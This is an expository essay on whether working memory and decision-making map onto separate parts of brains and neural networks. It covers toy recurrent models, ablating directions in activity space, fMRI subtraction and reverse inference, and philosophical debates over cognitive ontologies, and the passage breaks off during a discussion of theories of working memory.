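# Whether cognitive functions such as working memory and decision-making map onto separate parts of brains and neural networks

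## What it means to map a cognitive function onto part of a network

Working memory is the capacity to keep a little information available for a few seconds after the senses stop receiving it. Decision-making is the capacity to choose between options based on evidence. Psychologists count both as cognitive functions and test them with different tasks. In a simple test of working memory, a spot flashes somewhere on a screen and disappears, and three seconds later the subject, often a monkey, must look at where it was. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes a common test of decision-making, in which trained monkeys watch a cloud of randomly moving dots for a few seconds and report with an eye movement which way the dots drift. The direction is obvious when most of the dots move together, but when only a few do, the monkey has to pool weak evidence over time.

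The brain might have separate mechanisms for remembering a location and judging noisy motion, or it might have one mechanism on which the two tasks make different demands. Murray, Jaramillo and Wang (2017), in *Working Memory and Decision-Making in a Frontoparietal Circuit Model*, point to a type of circuit that can do both tasks, in which neurons excite each other strongly enough to keep a pattern of activity going. In simulations of such circuits, according to *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks*, the two tasks differ only in their input. The circuit receives one stimulus in the memory task and conflicting stimuli in the decision task.

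A toy version shows how this could be. Take a single artificial neuron whose activity at each moment equals its previous activity plus whatever input arrives:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

An input of +1 means "right" and −1 means "left". In the memory task, one input of +1 arrives, followed by three seconds of zeros. The activity stays at 1, so its sign still gives the correct answer at the end. In the dots task, the inputs might be +1, −1, +1, +1. The activity ends at 2, and its sign gives the answer "right". The neuron is the same in both tasks, but an experimenter would probably call it a memory cell after running only the first task and a decision cell after running only the second.

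### Tasks, labels, computations and parts

The two experimenters would be conflating four things that need separate names. A *task* is a defined set of inputs, instructions and correct responses. A *function label* is a name, such as "working memory", for what a group of tasks supposedly requires. A *computation* is the transformation a system carries out on its inputs and states, described without reference to the task it serves. The toy neuron's computation is adding each input to the running total. A *part* is any portion of a network that someone singles out for explanation, such as a brain region, a set of neurons or a set of connections. The toy example has two tasks and two function labels, but one computation and one part.

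In practice, labels for cognitive functions don't match tasks one to one. *How to build a cognitive ontology* points out that psychologists have no standard task for working memory. They use both the forward digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits, and the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence and respond when an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. Repeating a list is fairly passive, whereas the n-back task requires people to keep updating what they hold in memory. A single task can also get different labels. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people sort cards by a rule that they must work out and that changes without warning. Van Stee (2025), in *Apples and oranges*, notes that researchers file studies with this task under "working memory" or "task-switching", even when the studies compare exactly the same conditions.

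Even the name of a task does not fully specify what an experiment compares. In the Sternberg task, people memorize a short list and then judge whether a test item was on it. An experimenter can compare long lists with short ones, or items that were on the list with items that were not, and van Stee observes that these are different experimental contrasts. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012), a scheme for classifying behavioral experiments, therefore describes a task by its stimuli, instructions and expected responses.

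The step from task to function usually rests on an assumption that the philosopher Dan Burnston sets out in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*. In what he calls the standard explanatory framework, categories like memory and attention are real kinds, they explain behavior, and neural activity realizes them. Giving someone a task is then a way of measuring the function. If the assumption is false for some category, an experiment can be sound as a study of a task and still reveal little about the function named in the paper's title.

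A theory's *cognitive ontology* is the set of mental capacities and processes it posits. For example, one theory of reading posits two processes, sounding words out and recognizing them whole, where a simpler theory posits one. Researchers also use the phrase for a standard vocabulary that lets laboratories pool their results. One such vocabulary is Cognitive Atlas, an online project led by the psychologist Russell Poldrack, which lists mental concepts separately from experimental tasks. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define an ontology in a way that fits this use, as a formal description of the concepts that people in a field assume to exist and of how those concepts relate. Philosophers sometimes use the phrase more abstractly, for the types of entity that a theory of the mind may contain, such as states or processes, innate modules or learned associations.

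Whether working memory and decision-making are separate depends on which mechanisms exist, so agreeing on terms would not settle it. Even if every laboratory applied "working memory" to the same tasks, those tasks could draw on several mechanisms, or on one that decision-making also uses. The more abstract question of what kind of thing a cognitive function is does have some bearing, since a theorist who recognizes only continuous processes will list different functions from one who recognizes self-contained modules.

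### Ways for parts to line up with functions

Given a list of functions and a list of parts, there are four ways the two can correspond. Reading each from parts to functions:

- *One-to-one.* Each function has its own part, and that part serves nothing else. Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, illustrate the idea with fear, although they reject it. A dedicated set of neurons would produce every instance of fear, in every person and setting, and would produce no other kind of mental event.
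- *One-to-many.* One part serves several functions. A patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, got the name "visual word form area" because it responds to written words. Viola (2017), in *Carving Mind at Brain's Joints*, relates that it also takes part in processing how animals look and in combining touch with sight.
- *Many-to-one.* Several parts can each deliver the same function, a situation that biologists call degeneracy. People can read a familiar word aloud by applying spelling rules or by recognizing the whole word. *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function* assigns a neural system to each strategy and holds that a reader's reliance on one or the other depends partly on teaching and practice.
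- *Many-to-many.* Parts serve several functions, and functions draw on several parts. *Interacting with an estimated cognitive ontology* presents a statistical model of this kind. Each task engages several unobserved components, and each component draws on several brain regions. The model consists of two sets of probabilities: that a task engages a given component, and that a component activates a given voxel, a small cube of tissue in a brain scan.

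Which of these mappings holds depends on how functions and parts are divided. Reading aloud is many-to-one if it counts as a single function, but if sounding out and whole-word recognition count as two functions, each may turn out to have its own part. Parts can also be split. Viola raises the possibility that what anatomists treat as one region contains two populations of neurons with different functions, in which case a one-to-many region would become two one-to-one populations. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a mapping that isn't one-to-one is a reason to revise the functions, revise the parts, or stop expecting one-to-one mappings.

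The mapping may also differ between people. Studies of memory often assume that most people perform a given task with similar patterns of neural activity. *Multiple brain activation patterns underlying successful visual short-term memory* considers the alternative that different people use different neural systems for the same task. If they do, an average across them might show a pattern that none of them has.

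In all four mappings, a part can be spread across many locations. Westlin and colleagues distinguish between assuming that a function has a confined location and assuming that it has a unique neural basis. A pattern of activity across the whole brain could belong to only one function. Defining what it means to single out and remove such a pattern requires a little geometry.

### Units, directions and ablation

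An artificial neural network consists of *units*, the artificial counterparts of neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function to get a single number, its activity. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. When neuroscientists apply the same mathematics to a brain, a unit is one recorded neuron and its activity is usually its firing rate.

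In a *recurrent* network, the units also feed back into themselves and each other, so activity at one moment depends on activity the moment before. The toy neuron from the memory and dots tasks is about the smallest possible recurrent network, a single unit that feeds its own activity back with a weight of 1. Without feedback, a network's activity would fade soon after its input stopped, so the network couldn't remember the input.

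In a network of $D$ units, the activity of every unit at one moment forms a list of $D$ numbers. This list is a vector $\mathbf{h}$, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. With two units, the space is a plane, with the first unit's activity on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A *direction* in the space specifies the proportions in which units are combined, such as equal amounts of both. A *subspace* contains every point that can be reached by combining a given set of directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. A group of units also defines a subspace, which consists of all combinations of those units' axes. But most subspaces lie at an angle to the axes, so many units contribute to each of them.

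*Ablation* means removing or silencing a part to see what the system can no longer do. To ablate a unit, an experimenter sets its activity to zero. To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) give a general form of the operation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. A matrix $Q$ re-expresses the activity in new coordinates, $\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h}$. The experimenter sets the chosen coordinates to zero and applies $Q^{-1}$ to convert back to units, and the network continues running with the altered activity. In a recurrent network, this has to happen at every time step, because feedback could otherwise restore the removed activity.

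In a *double dissociation*, one ablation or injury impairs function A but spares B, and another impairs B but spares A. Neuroscientists have long treated this as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate mechanisms, though the inference has limits.

### Why "distributed" and "modular" are not opposites

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast two ways for a network to represent things. In a *local* representation, each thing has its own unit. In a *distributed* representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. Modularity is defined by the effects of disruption rather than by how activity is spread over units. A network is *modular* if it divides into parts that an experimenter can disrupt separately, each with its own effect on function.

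In 1986, Hinton and colleagues described a common belief that distributed representations conflict with the evidence for localized functions in the brain. They replied that distributed patterns occur inside localized modules, so the representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". One module might deal with mental images and another with sentence structure, while two different images would be two patterns over the same units.

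Their modules are still separate groups of units. Two units are enough to show that a network can be modular without any such grouping. Suppose the network has to keep track of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The memory task needs only $a$, and the dots task needs only $b$. The network stores them as

$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(a+b,\; a-b).$$

Each unit's activity depends on both numbers. The rest of the network recovers $a$ by adding the two activities and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$, and $b$ by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activities are about 2.83 and 1.41, and these calculations give 3 and 1.

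Silencing the first unit changes the readout of $a$ to $(a-b)/2$ and the readout of $b$ to $(b-a)/2$. In the numerical case, they give 1 and −1 instead of 3 and 1. This impairs both tasks, and the two readouts now carry the same quantity with opposite signs. Silencing the second unit also impairs both tasks, because both readouts become $(a+b)/2$. An experimenter who could only silence units could not impair one task without impairing the other, and might reasonably conclude that memory and decision share a single mechanism.

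Now leave both units in place and delete the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The amount of activity along that direction is exactly $a$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbf{h}' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(b,\; -b),$$

from which the readout of $a$ gives 0 and the readout of $b$ gives $b$, untouched. Deleting the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ does the reverse. That is a complete double dissociation, in a network where neither unit is specialized. The two functions have separate parts, but the parts are directions at 45 degrees to the units' axes. In the notation of Saha and colleagues, the right $Q$ is a rotation combined with a reflection, and it turns $\mathbf{h}$ into $(a, b)$.

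Distributed activity does not guarantee separable parts, however. If the toy neuron that added up its inputs had its running total spread over a hundred units, each carrying a small share, the representation would be distributed, but it would still contain only one number, and both tasks would depend on that number. Deleting the direction that carries it would ruin both tasks, and no other direction matters to either. Looking at single units would not reliably distinguish this network from the two-unit one, because every unit in both networks takes part in both tasks. Ablating directions does distinguish them, if the experimenter can find the right directions. In the two-unit case, the formula for $\mathbf{h}$ gave those directions.

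Trained networks come with no such formula, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, have to choose the parts themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that obvious candidates such as neurons, weights and attention heads (components of language models that move information between words) often don't match any meaningful role. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that the names for the parts come from the interpreters, who bring their own categories and boundaries to the network.

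To map cognitive functions onto a trained network, an experimenter first has to find out whether it has parts, either units or directions in activity space, that can be disrupted separately, and which tasks each disruption affects. If it does, the experimenter also needs a reason to call one of those parts "working memory" or "decision-making", since a plain description of its computation might cover everything the evidence supports.

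## Brain imaging finds the same regions in different tasks

To look for the part of the brain behind a function in healthy people, researchers usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity by a few seconds. Much of the brain is active during any task, so a map of activity during a working memory task is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers therefore scan people in two conditions that ideally differ in a single mental process and subtract one map from the other. They then label the remaining regions with the name of that process.

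### What a subtraction isolates

Subtraction depends on pure insertion, the assumption that an experimenter can add a step to a task without changing the other steps. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, think this assumption is false in many cases, perhaps most. In their example, people watch a series of pictures, and in a second condition they also press a button whenever a new picture appears. The button press is meant to add only the planning and making of a movement, but people who have to respond to new pictures will probably watch more closely, so activity in visual areas will change too.

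Varying the difficulty of a task instead of adding a step has the same problem. In the Sternberg task, a longer list increases the load on memory, but it may also upset people who find they can't remember it. Harder trials also usually take longer, and the fMRI signal adds up over time, so a region that works for an extra fifth of a second will look more active whatever it is doing.

Naming tasks after functions makes this overlap easy to miss. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Researchers who write that instead of "Sternberg task" are making a theoretical claim that the task isolates a process called working memory, and many of them probably don't notice.

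### From activity back to a process

Even if subtraction isolated one process perfectly, other processes might activate the same region. Poldrack and Yarkoni imagine a completely pure test of working memory that reliably activates the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. This would show that working memory is sufficient to activate the region, but not that activity there means someone is using working memory.

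Going from activity to process is called *reverse inference*. Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let $M$ be the event that the mental process is engaged and $A$ the event that the region is active. Suppose, for illustration, that the region is active in 80% of experiments that engage the process and 40% of those that don't, and that before looking at the scan we think the process is as likely as not to be engaged. Then

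$$P(M \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(A)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

In 100 such experiments, 50 would engage the process, and 40 of those would activate the region. Of the other 50, 20 would also activate it. The process would therefore be engaged in 40 of the 60 experiments that activate the region, so seeing activation raises the probability that the process was engaged from 50% to 67%. Activation is some evidence of the process, but inferring the process from it would be wrong a third of the time.

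The inference is weak mainly because the region is also active in 40% of experiments without the process. If that figure were only 5%, the posterior would be 0.94. With the original activation rates and a prior of 0.1, the posterior is only 0.18. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* explains that automated tools often set the prior to 0.5 by convention so that common terms don't dominate rare ones. Their output is therefore not the probability that a particular person in a particular experiment was using the process.

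In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) applied this calculation to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. Using a database of published imaging results, he found that activity there gave only limited additional evidence that a task involved language. He urged caution with reverse inference wherever a region's selectivity is weak or unknown, but did not conclude that the method is worthless.

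People outside the laboratory often ignore that caution. Poldrack, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quotes a press account of voters in a scanner that treated activity in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, as evidence that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. The front of the insula is also active in studies of pain, sustained attention, speech sounds, empathy and working memory, among other things.

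Large databases can estimate how selective a region is. Neurosynth, a project that Yarkoni led, uses software to extract activity coordinates and words from published papers. It covered over 10,000 studies by the time of Poldrack and Yarkoni's review. Chang and colleagues used it to study the front of the insula. They found that nearly all kinds of task activate the region, but activity there best predicts task-switching and the inhibition of responses, so it is more informative about some processes than others. The method is crude, because the software can't reliably tell whether a paper reported an increase or a decrease in activity.

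### One region, many unlike tasks

In 2005 the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued that the problem was the labels given to brain regions. Their main example was a fusiform patch called the visual word form area, which is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. The philosopher Klein's *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* lists other comparisons they collected. The same patch is more active when people name pictures than when they read the names of objects, when they decide how an object is used rather than how big it is, when they name patches of color, and when they read braille words by touch rather than braille nonwords. Some of these tasks involve no visible words, and reading braille involves no vision.

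Price and Friston thought the patch has one function rather than many, and that psychologists had described it too narrowly. A good label would cover every task that activates the region, and they proposed "sensorimotor integration". If every region had a label like this, activity and function would each predict the other. In the worked example, the label would be general enough to reduce the 0.4 to zero.

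Klein objects that a label can always be made true by making it vague. Pistons in a diesel truck normally help to drive the wheels, but when the driver uses the engine brake, they slow the truck down. A description that covers both, such as "affects the truck's speed", is true of almost everything under the hood. "Sensorimotor integration" has the same defect. Much of the cortex integrates sensation with movement, so the label doesn't explain why reading activates this patch rather than another, and it is hard to think of a theory of reading that it would rule out.

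I don't think the piston case rules out useful general labels. "Compresses gas in a cylinder" covers both uses of the piston and excludes most of the engine. But that label describes what the piston does to its inputs, whereas "sensorimotor integration" is still a broad name for a kind of task.

### A hundred tasks in six people

Pooling results from separate laboratories mixes differences between tasks with differences between people, scanners and methods. In *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain*, Nakai and Nishimoto (2020) avoided this by scanning the same six people over three days while each did 103 tasks. The tasks ranged from pressing a button to doing sums, judging poems, recalling the past and imagining the future. Each trial lasted 6 to 12 seconds. Nobody explained the tasks beforehand, so participants relied on on-screen instructions.

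Nakai and Nishimoto fitted a regression for every voxel in the cortex, with one weight per task. This gave each task its own map of weights, and they measured how similar two tasks were by correlating their maps. A clustering procedure arranged the tasks in a tree, with similar tasks on neighboring branches. They divided the tree by eye into six large clusters, which they named visual, auditory, motor, language, memory and introspection.

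The memory cluster contained mental arithmetic as well as tasks of remembering digits and letters. There was no decision-making cluster. A task called "DecideFood" was in the visual cluster, close to a task of rating how delicious food looked in pictures. One task is weak evidence, but it suggests that a choice about pictures can resemble other tasks with pictures more than it resembles choices in general. A list of functions based on these six clusters would include something like working memory but not decision-making.

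The boundaries between clusters were also blurred in the brain. In the left inferior parietal lobule, toward the back of the brain, Nakai and Nishimoto selected three voxels, one above another. All three responded to calculation and logical inference. The bottom one also responded to motor tasks, the top one to visual tasks, and the middle one to some of each.

In a second model, Nakai and Nishimoto replaced the 103 task names with scores on 715 terms from Neurosynth, such as "working memory" and "reading". They trained it on about 80% of the tasks and used it to predict brain activity during the rest. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.32, and predictions were better than chance in about 86% of cortical voxels. Controlling for simple visual, auditory and motor features lowered these figures slightly, to 0.29 and 82%.

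They also ran the analysis backward, from brain activity to task. When they compared the correct task with each of the other 102 in turn, the correct one scored higher 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two tasks is easier than picking one out of 103. The tasks were also new only to the model of the person being tested, because the scores describing each task came from the other five people's brain activity during it. This shows that different people's brains respond to a given task in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the 715 terms name real components of the mind.

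Successful decoding also doesn't show where a function is carried out. *Representations and decodability of diverse cognitive functions* (Nakai and Nishimoto, 2022) reports that tasks could be decoded from several parts of the brain in the same data. Accuracy was 95% from the cortex, 92% from the cerebellum and 86% from structures beneath the cortex. Tasks that resembled each other in the cortex mostly did so in the cerebellum too, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of similarities. If working memory tasks can be decoded from all three parts, any of them might carry out the function, or might only receive signals from a part that does.

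### Three executive tasks in the same people

Executive functions are the processes people use to manage demanding tasks, such as updating what they hold in memory, switching rules and suppressing a response. In *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture*, Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2024) tested 37 people on one task for each of these. They used the scanning and analysis methods of the Human Connectome Project, a large effort to map the brain's connections. These methods align people's brains by their connections and tissue properties as well as their folds, so averaging across people loses less detail.

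All three tasks used pictures of faces and houses, and each had an easy and a hard version:

- In the n-back task, people compared each picture with the previous one or with the one three steps back.
- In the switching task, a colored border indicated which of two judgments to make, for example whether a face was male or female or whether it was a child's or an adult's. The color stayed the same throughout easy blocks and varied in hard ones.
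- In the stop-signal task, people classified pictures by pressing buttons. In hard blocks, a black circle appeared on a third of trials, telling them to withhold the response.

Subtracting activity in the easy version of each task from activity in the hard version produced three maps that overlapped considerably. The researchers divided each side of the cortex into 180 areas, and 31 of these were significantly more active in the hard version of all three tasks, on at least one side. The 31 included nine of the ten areas in what Assem and colleagues call the multiple-demand core, a set of frontal and parietal areas that earlier work had found to respond to many kinds of difficulty. The overlap also appeared within individuals, so it did not come from averaging across people who each used different areas for different tasks.

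Each task also had its own pattern of activity. Switching mostly engaged the left hemisphere and the dorsal attention network, a set of regions involved in directing attention. Stopping engaged the right hemisphere and the cingulo-opercular network. The default mode network usually becomes less active during demanding tasks, and its activity fell least in the n-back comparison.

Even inside the shared areas, activity differed between tasks. In one area on the right side of the frontal lobe, activity peaked near the upper edge for stopping and near the lower edge for switching. Scans of 210 other people at rest showed a matching arrangement. The area's connections resembled the stopping map at a point near the upper edge, the n-back map at a point in the middle, and the switching map at a point near the lower edge. Activity often peaked at the border between a core area and a neighboring network.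 To check that blurring had not created these peaks, Assem and colleagues simulated areas with uniform activity, blurred them and repeated the analysis, and found no sharp peaks.

Assem and colleagues propose that specialized networks recruit the nearest part of a shared territory. On this view, updating, switching and stopping neither have separate regions nor form a single process.

People were slower in the hard version of every task, by roughly 200 to 340 milliseconds, so some of the shared activity might reflect longer processing rather than a shared computation. The stop-signal task also violates pure insertion, because adding the possibility of stopping changed how people did the rest of the task. On ordinary trials, when no circle appeared, they took 1,063 milliseconds to respond in blocks with stop signals and 722 milliseconds in blocks without. The resulting map therefore includes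 activity from waiting and watching for a signal as well as from stopping.

### What a shared voxel can contain

The voxels in both studies were 2 millimeters on each side. That is small for fMRI, but each voxel still contains very many neurons, and the scanner records one signal for all of them. If a voxel becomes active in two tasks, the same neurons may serve both, or neighboring groups may each serve one. Assem and colleagues argue that poor resolution doesn't explain all the overlap, partly because recordings from monkeys show similar overlap in single neurons.

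Even if two tasks used the same neurons, the question would remain open. In the two-unit network that stored $a$ and $b$, both units took part in both tasks, yet the tasks had separate directions in activity space. A voxel containing both units would give a single reading, and nobody could recover the two directions from it. Comparing patterns across many voxels helps to distinguish tasks, but it does not recover the activity of the individual units averaged within each voxel.

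Poor time resolution also limits fMRI. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that most psychological processes unfold over milliseconds, while an fMRI map combines everything that happens during an episode. If two functions use the same components in a different order, their maps might be nearly identical. The toy neuron that added up its inputs is an extreme case, since its memory and dots tasks differed only in which inputs arrived at which times.

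### Whether the labels should change

If the overlap is real, one response is to use brain data to decide which labels to keep. Poldrack and Yarkoni give a good argument for taking the data seriously. They compare two hypothetical psychological models, one that explains 92% of the variation in some behavior with one parameter and another that explains 93% with eight. Judged on behavior alone, the simpler model is better. But if each of the eight parameters corresponded to a well-defined biological variable, while the single parameter correlated vaguely with activity everywhere, the larger model would probably be more useful to science.

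According to Klein, Lenartowicz and colleagues gathered published brain maps in 2010 for four supposed components of cognitive control: working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task-switching. They then trained a classifier to tell the maps apart. It did reasonably well except with the task-switching maps, which were hard to distinguish from the others. That might be a reason to drop task-switching from the list of functions.

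Assem and colleagues used finer brain maps, had the same people do every task, and found a distinctive pattern of activity for task-switching. Their results make it look premature to reject task-switching as a function, and show that a label can fail a data-driven test because the data are too coarse. They don't establish that task-switching is a real function, since the hard blocks also required people to keep two rules ready.

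Yarkoni, Poldrack and others had earlier called for rebuilding the list of mental functions from brain data, but in their 2016 review Poldrack and Yarkoni rejected relying on brain data alone. They argued that the division of the brain that best fits imaging data need not match any useful division of psychology. They considered it extremely unlikely that a single region or network corresponds neatly to working memory. The six clusters from the 103-task study support their caution, because a list of functions based on those clusters would depend on which tasks the researchers chose and where they cut the clustering tree.

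The philosopher Michael Anderson explains the overlap with his theory of neural reuse, which holds that evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses, so functions differ mainly in which regions work together. The theory accounts for the fusiform patch without a vague label, and it fits the three executive tasks well because a shared core works with different other regions in each. However, a core that always did the same general job, such as responding to difficulty, would produce much the same maps. The shifts inside core areas also suggest that the tasks may not reuse exactly the same tissue.

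If a region's contribution depends on which other regions it is working with, perhaps the function we assign to it should too. Klein and another philosopher, Joe Dewhurst, defend versions of this idea. For Klein, reverse inference is valid within a context. For example, if a region performs word recognition whenever people read, then activity there while someone is reading indicates word recognition. The relevant context is the network the region is part of at the time, and the task is only a rough guide to that network.

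Klein applies this to moral decision-making. Moral dilemmas activate a fairly stable set of regions that also become active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. He infers that moral reasoning is a special case of this social thinking, and that different dilemmas place different demands on one network. So a decision task might belong with tasks that aren't about deciding, as "DecideFood" did.

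It is hard to tell when two contexts are the same. Klein gives the example of a region that responds more to faces than to houses. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues took the difference as evidence of a specialized module for faces, while Alumit Ishai, James Haxby and colleagues took a similar difference as variation within one distributed system for recognizing objects. They disagreed about whether recognizing a face and recognizing a house are different tasks, and the size of the difference in activity couldn't settle that. Someone could likewise defend grouping 103 tasks into six contexts or counting each task as its own context.

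This is a reason to begin with tasks. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that a useful list of functions depends on a useful list of tasks, and Burnston has also defended a task-based approach. van Stee makes the practical argument that researchers may never agree on what self-reflection is, but they can agree on which words appeared on the screen. The label "self-reflection" also covers different tasks, which makes their differences easy to miss. In many imaging studies, people had about two seconds to judge whether an adjective such as "ambitious" described them. This task came from memory research, where short presentations made sense. In another study, people reflected freely for 9.9 seconds, the time needed for five scans.

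*How to build a cognitive ontology* turns the approach into a procedure. Researchers would collect the tasks associated with a concept, group them by several criteria, weight the criteria according to their purpose, test the resulting groups and only then name them. The criteria might include the tasks' history, the similarity of their brain maps and experts' opinions. In an invented example, five working memory tasks fall into two groups, which are named "maintenance" and "manipulation".

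This would prevent many bad comparisons, but the result depends heavily on the weights, and the proposal leaves the method for setting them to future research. The three executive tasks, for example, would form one group if the criterion were shared activity, but three if it were each task's strongest preferences. Starting from tasks makes the choice of criterion explicit but does not settle it.

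Other philosophers deny that there is a problem to solve. Adina Roskies points out that other sciences don't find one-to-one mappings between levels of description, so psychologists have no reason to expect them. Nonreductive physicalists hold more generally that mental states depend on the brain without each corresponding to a single kind of brain state. Tennis forehands, for example, are real even though no brain region is dedicated to them. Poldrack and Yarkoni concede that psychologists might reasonably keep the term "working memory" if the only accurate replacement were a long list of separate mechanisms.

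Overlapping activity doesn't contradict this position, but someone who holds it must still assume some mapping between processes and regions to use imaging as evidence for a psychological distinction. Henson (2006) proposed using qualitatively different patterns of activity to choose between psychological theories, such as one on which two tasks use the same processes and one on which they don't. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains that this requires assuming that, within the comparison, the same process doesn't rely on different regions. This assumption is much weaker than a one-to-one mapping across the whole brain, but without it, the differences between the n-back, switching and stopping maps wouldn't help determine whether the three tasks use separate functions.

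Pluralists, including Rick Dale, Eric Dietrich and Anthony Chemero, question whether there has to be one correct list of cognitive functions. Biologists classify organisms in several overlapping ways for different purposes, and psychologists might do the same with cognitive functions. Treating executive function as one system could be useful for studying why people who struggle with one demanding task often struggle with others, while dividing it into three functions could be better for predicting where brain activity will peak. Poldrack and Yarkoni are sympathetic to this view, and think many disputes in psychology are partly about words.

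Two lists of cognitive functions can both be acceptable if they differ only in grouping. But if they imply different answers about whether silencing the neurons that are active during stopping would also impair the n-back task, only one can be right about that, and fMRI can't determine which because it only observes activity.

### Labels built into the experiment

Most of these proposals use brain data to help choose labels. Jolien Francken, Marc Slors and Carl Craver argued in 2022 that the data can't provide a neutral basis for the choice, because identifying a mechanism already requires some idea of what it is for. *How to build a cognitive ontology* attributes this problem to two choices researchers have to make because causes in the brain are densely interconnected: how much detail to leave out, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

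For the three executive tasks, researchers have to decide how specifically to describe a mechanism and what to count as part of it. If they describe the mechanism as "a specialized network recruits nearby shared cortex", all three tasks use the same one. If they name the specialized network, each task has its own mechanism. The cingulo-opercular network might be part of the mechanism for stopping, or it might only keep people alert enough to stop. To choose between these, researchers would already need a view about what stopping includes, which the scans were supposed to reveal.

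Researchers rely on existing labels even earlier, when they choose the tasks. Assem and colleagues selected their three tasks to represent updating, switching and inhibition, functions that psychologists had already proposed from behavioral data. A study designed this way could find that these functions overlap, but is unlikely to reveal a fourth that nobody has named.

Nakai and Nishimoto studied a much wider range of tasks, and their clustering did not use any function labels. They used labels afterwards to interpret the clusters, matching each cluster's brain map with the Neurosynth maps for 715 terms, and described the result as objective. But those maps come from the words that earlier researchers used in their papers. The memory cluster matched "working memory" at least partly because researchers have long scanned people remembering digits and called it that. The best matches for the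 introspection cluster included "default mode" and "default network", which name a set of brain regions rather than anything people do.

Researchers who start with the wrong labels can still get results that conflict with those labels, as when task-switching failed to stand out in the data of Lenartowicz and colleagues, or when arithmetic was grouped with the memory tasks. But they can't work out the right labels from the scans alone.

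### Operations and representations instead of processes

Cowell, Barense and Sadil (2019), in *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory*, propose a different kind of replacement for labels such as "recollection". They think these labels fail because they combine an *operation*, a computation that the brain performs, with a *representation*, a pattern of neural firing that stands for something in the world. Recollection involves pattern completion, an operation in which part of a memory brings back the rest, and the representation of a unique combination of elements, such as a person, a place and a time.

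A region that is active during recollection may specialize in completing patterns or in storing complex combinations. Cowell and colleagues favor the second explanation for the visual pathway along the underside of the brain and the memory structures it leads to. Early areas represent simple features, later ones represent objects, and the hippocampus represents objects together with their context. Pattern completion can happen at any stage. The regions differ in what they represent rather than in whether they perform "perception" or "memory".

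They compare the use of process labels with nineteenth-century attempts to explain fermentation. Physiologists said that fragments of sugar molecules underwent fermentation, which only applied the name of the phenomenon to smaller pieces. Scientists later explained fermentation by identifying specific changes, such as adding or removing particular groups of atoms. In their view, saying that the hippocampus performs recollection repeats the physiologists' mistake.

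In these terms, the toy neuron's operation is addition and its content is evidence for left or right. The scheme also helps explain the 103-task study, in which several of the largest clusters corresponded to kinds of material, such as sounds, pictures or language.

But content can't explain everything. Assem and colleagues used the same faces and houses in all three tasks and still found different patterns in frontal and parietal cortex. Cowell and colleagues' claim is about other regions, though, and a defender could argue that the rules people hold in mind are also content. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary the rules while keeping the operation the same, and identify the operation by something other than the task's name.

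## Whether working memory is one capacity

The philosopher Gomez-Lavin (2024) writes in *Working Memory Is as Working Memory Does* that most definitions of working memory include both maintaining and manipulating information in pursuit of a goal. Psychologists agree much less about how it works. Gomez-Lavin cites a survey that lists nine different accounts.

### Separate stores or redirected attention

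In the best-known theory, which Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced in 1974, working memory consists of two separate stores and a controller. The *phonological loop* holds speech sounds, the *visuospatial sketchpad* holds images and locations, and the *central executive* directs attention and coordinates the two stores. Baddeley later added an *episodic buffer*, which combines the contents of the two stores with knowledge from long-term memory.

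Most adults copying a six-digit login code from a phone to a web page repeat the digits silently until they have typed them. A phone call before they finish will probably make them forget the code. In Baddeley's theory, the caller's words enter the phonological loop and displace the digits. Looking at a map should do less harm, because it mainly uses the sketchpad.

The main rival theory has no dedicated stores. Its defenders, including the psychologist Nelson Cowan and the neuroscientist Bradley Postle, think that people remember something briefly by directing attention to a representation in a sensory system or in long-term memory. Someone remembering a string of digits, for example, uses attention to keep the systems for hearing and producing speech active. This theory also predicts that a phone call will disrupt memory for the digits more than reading a map will, because the call needs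 those same speech systems. Interference between similar materials therefore can't settle whether there is a separate store.

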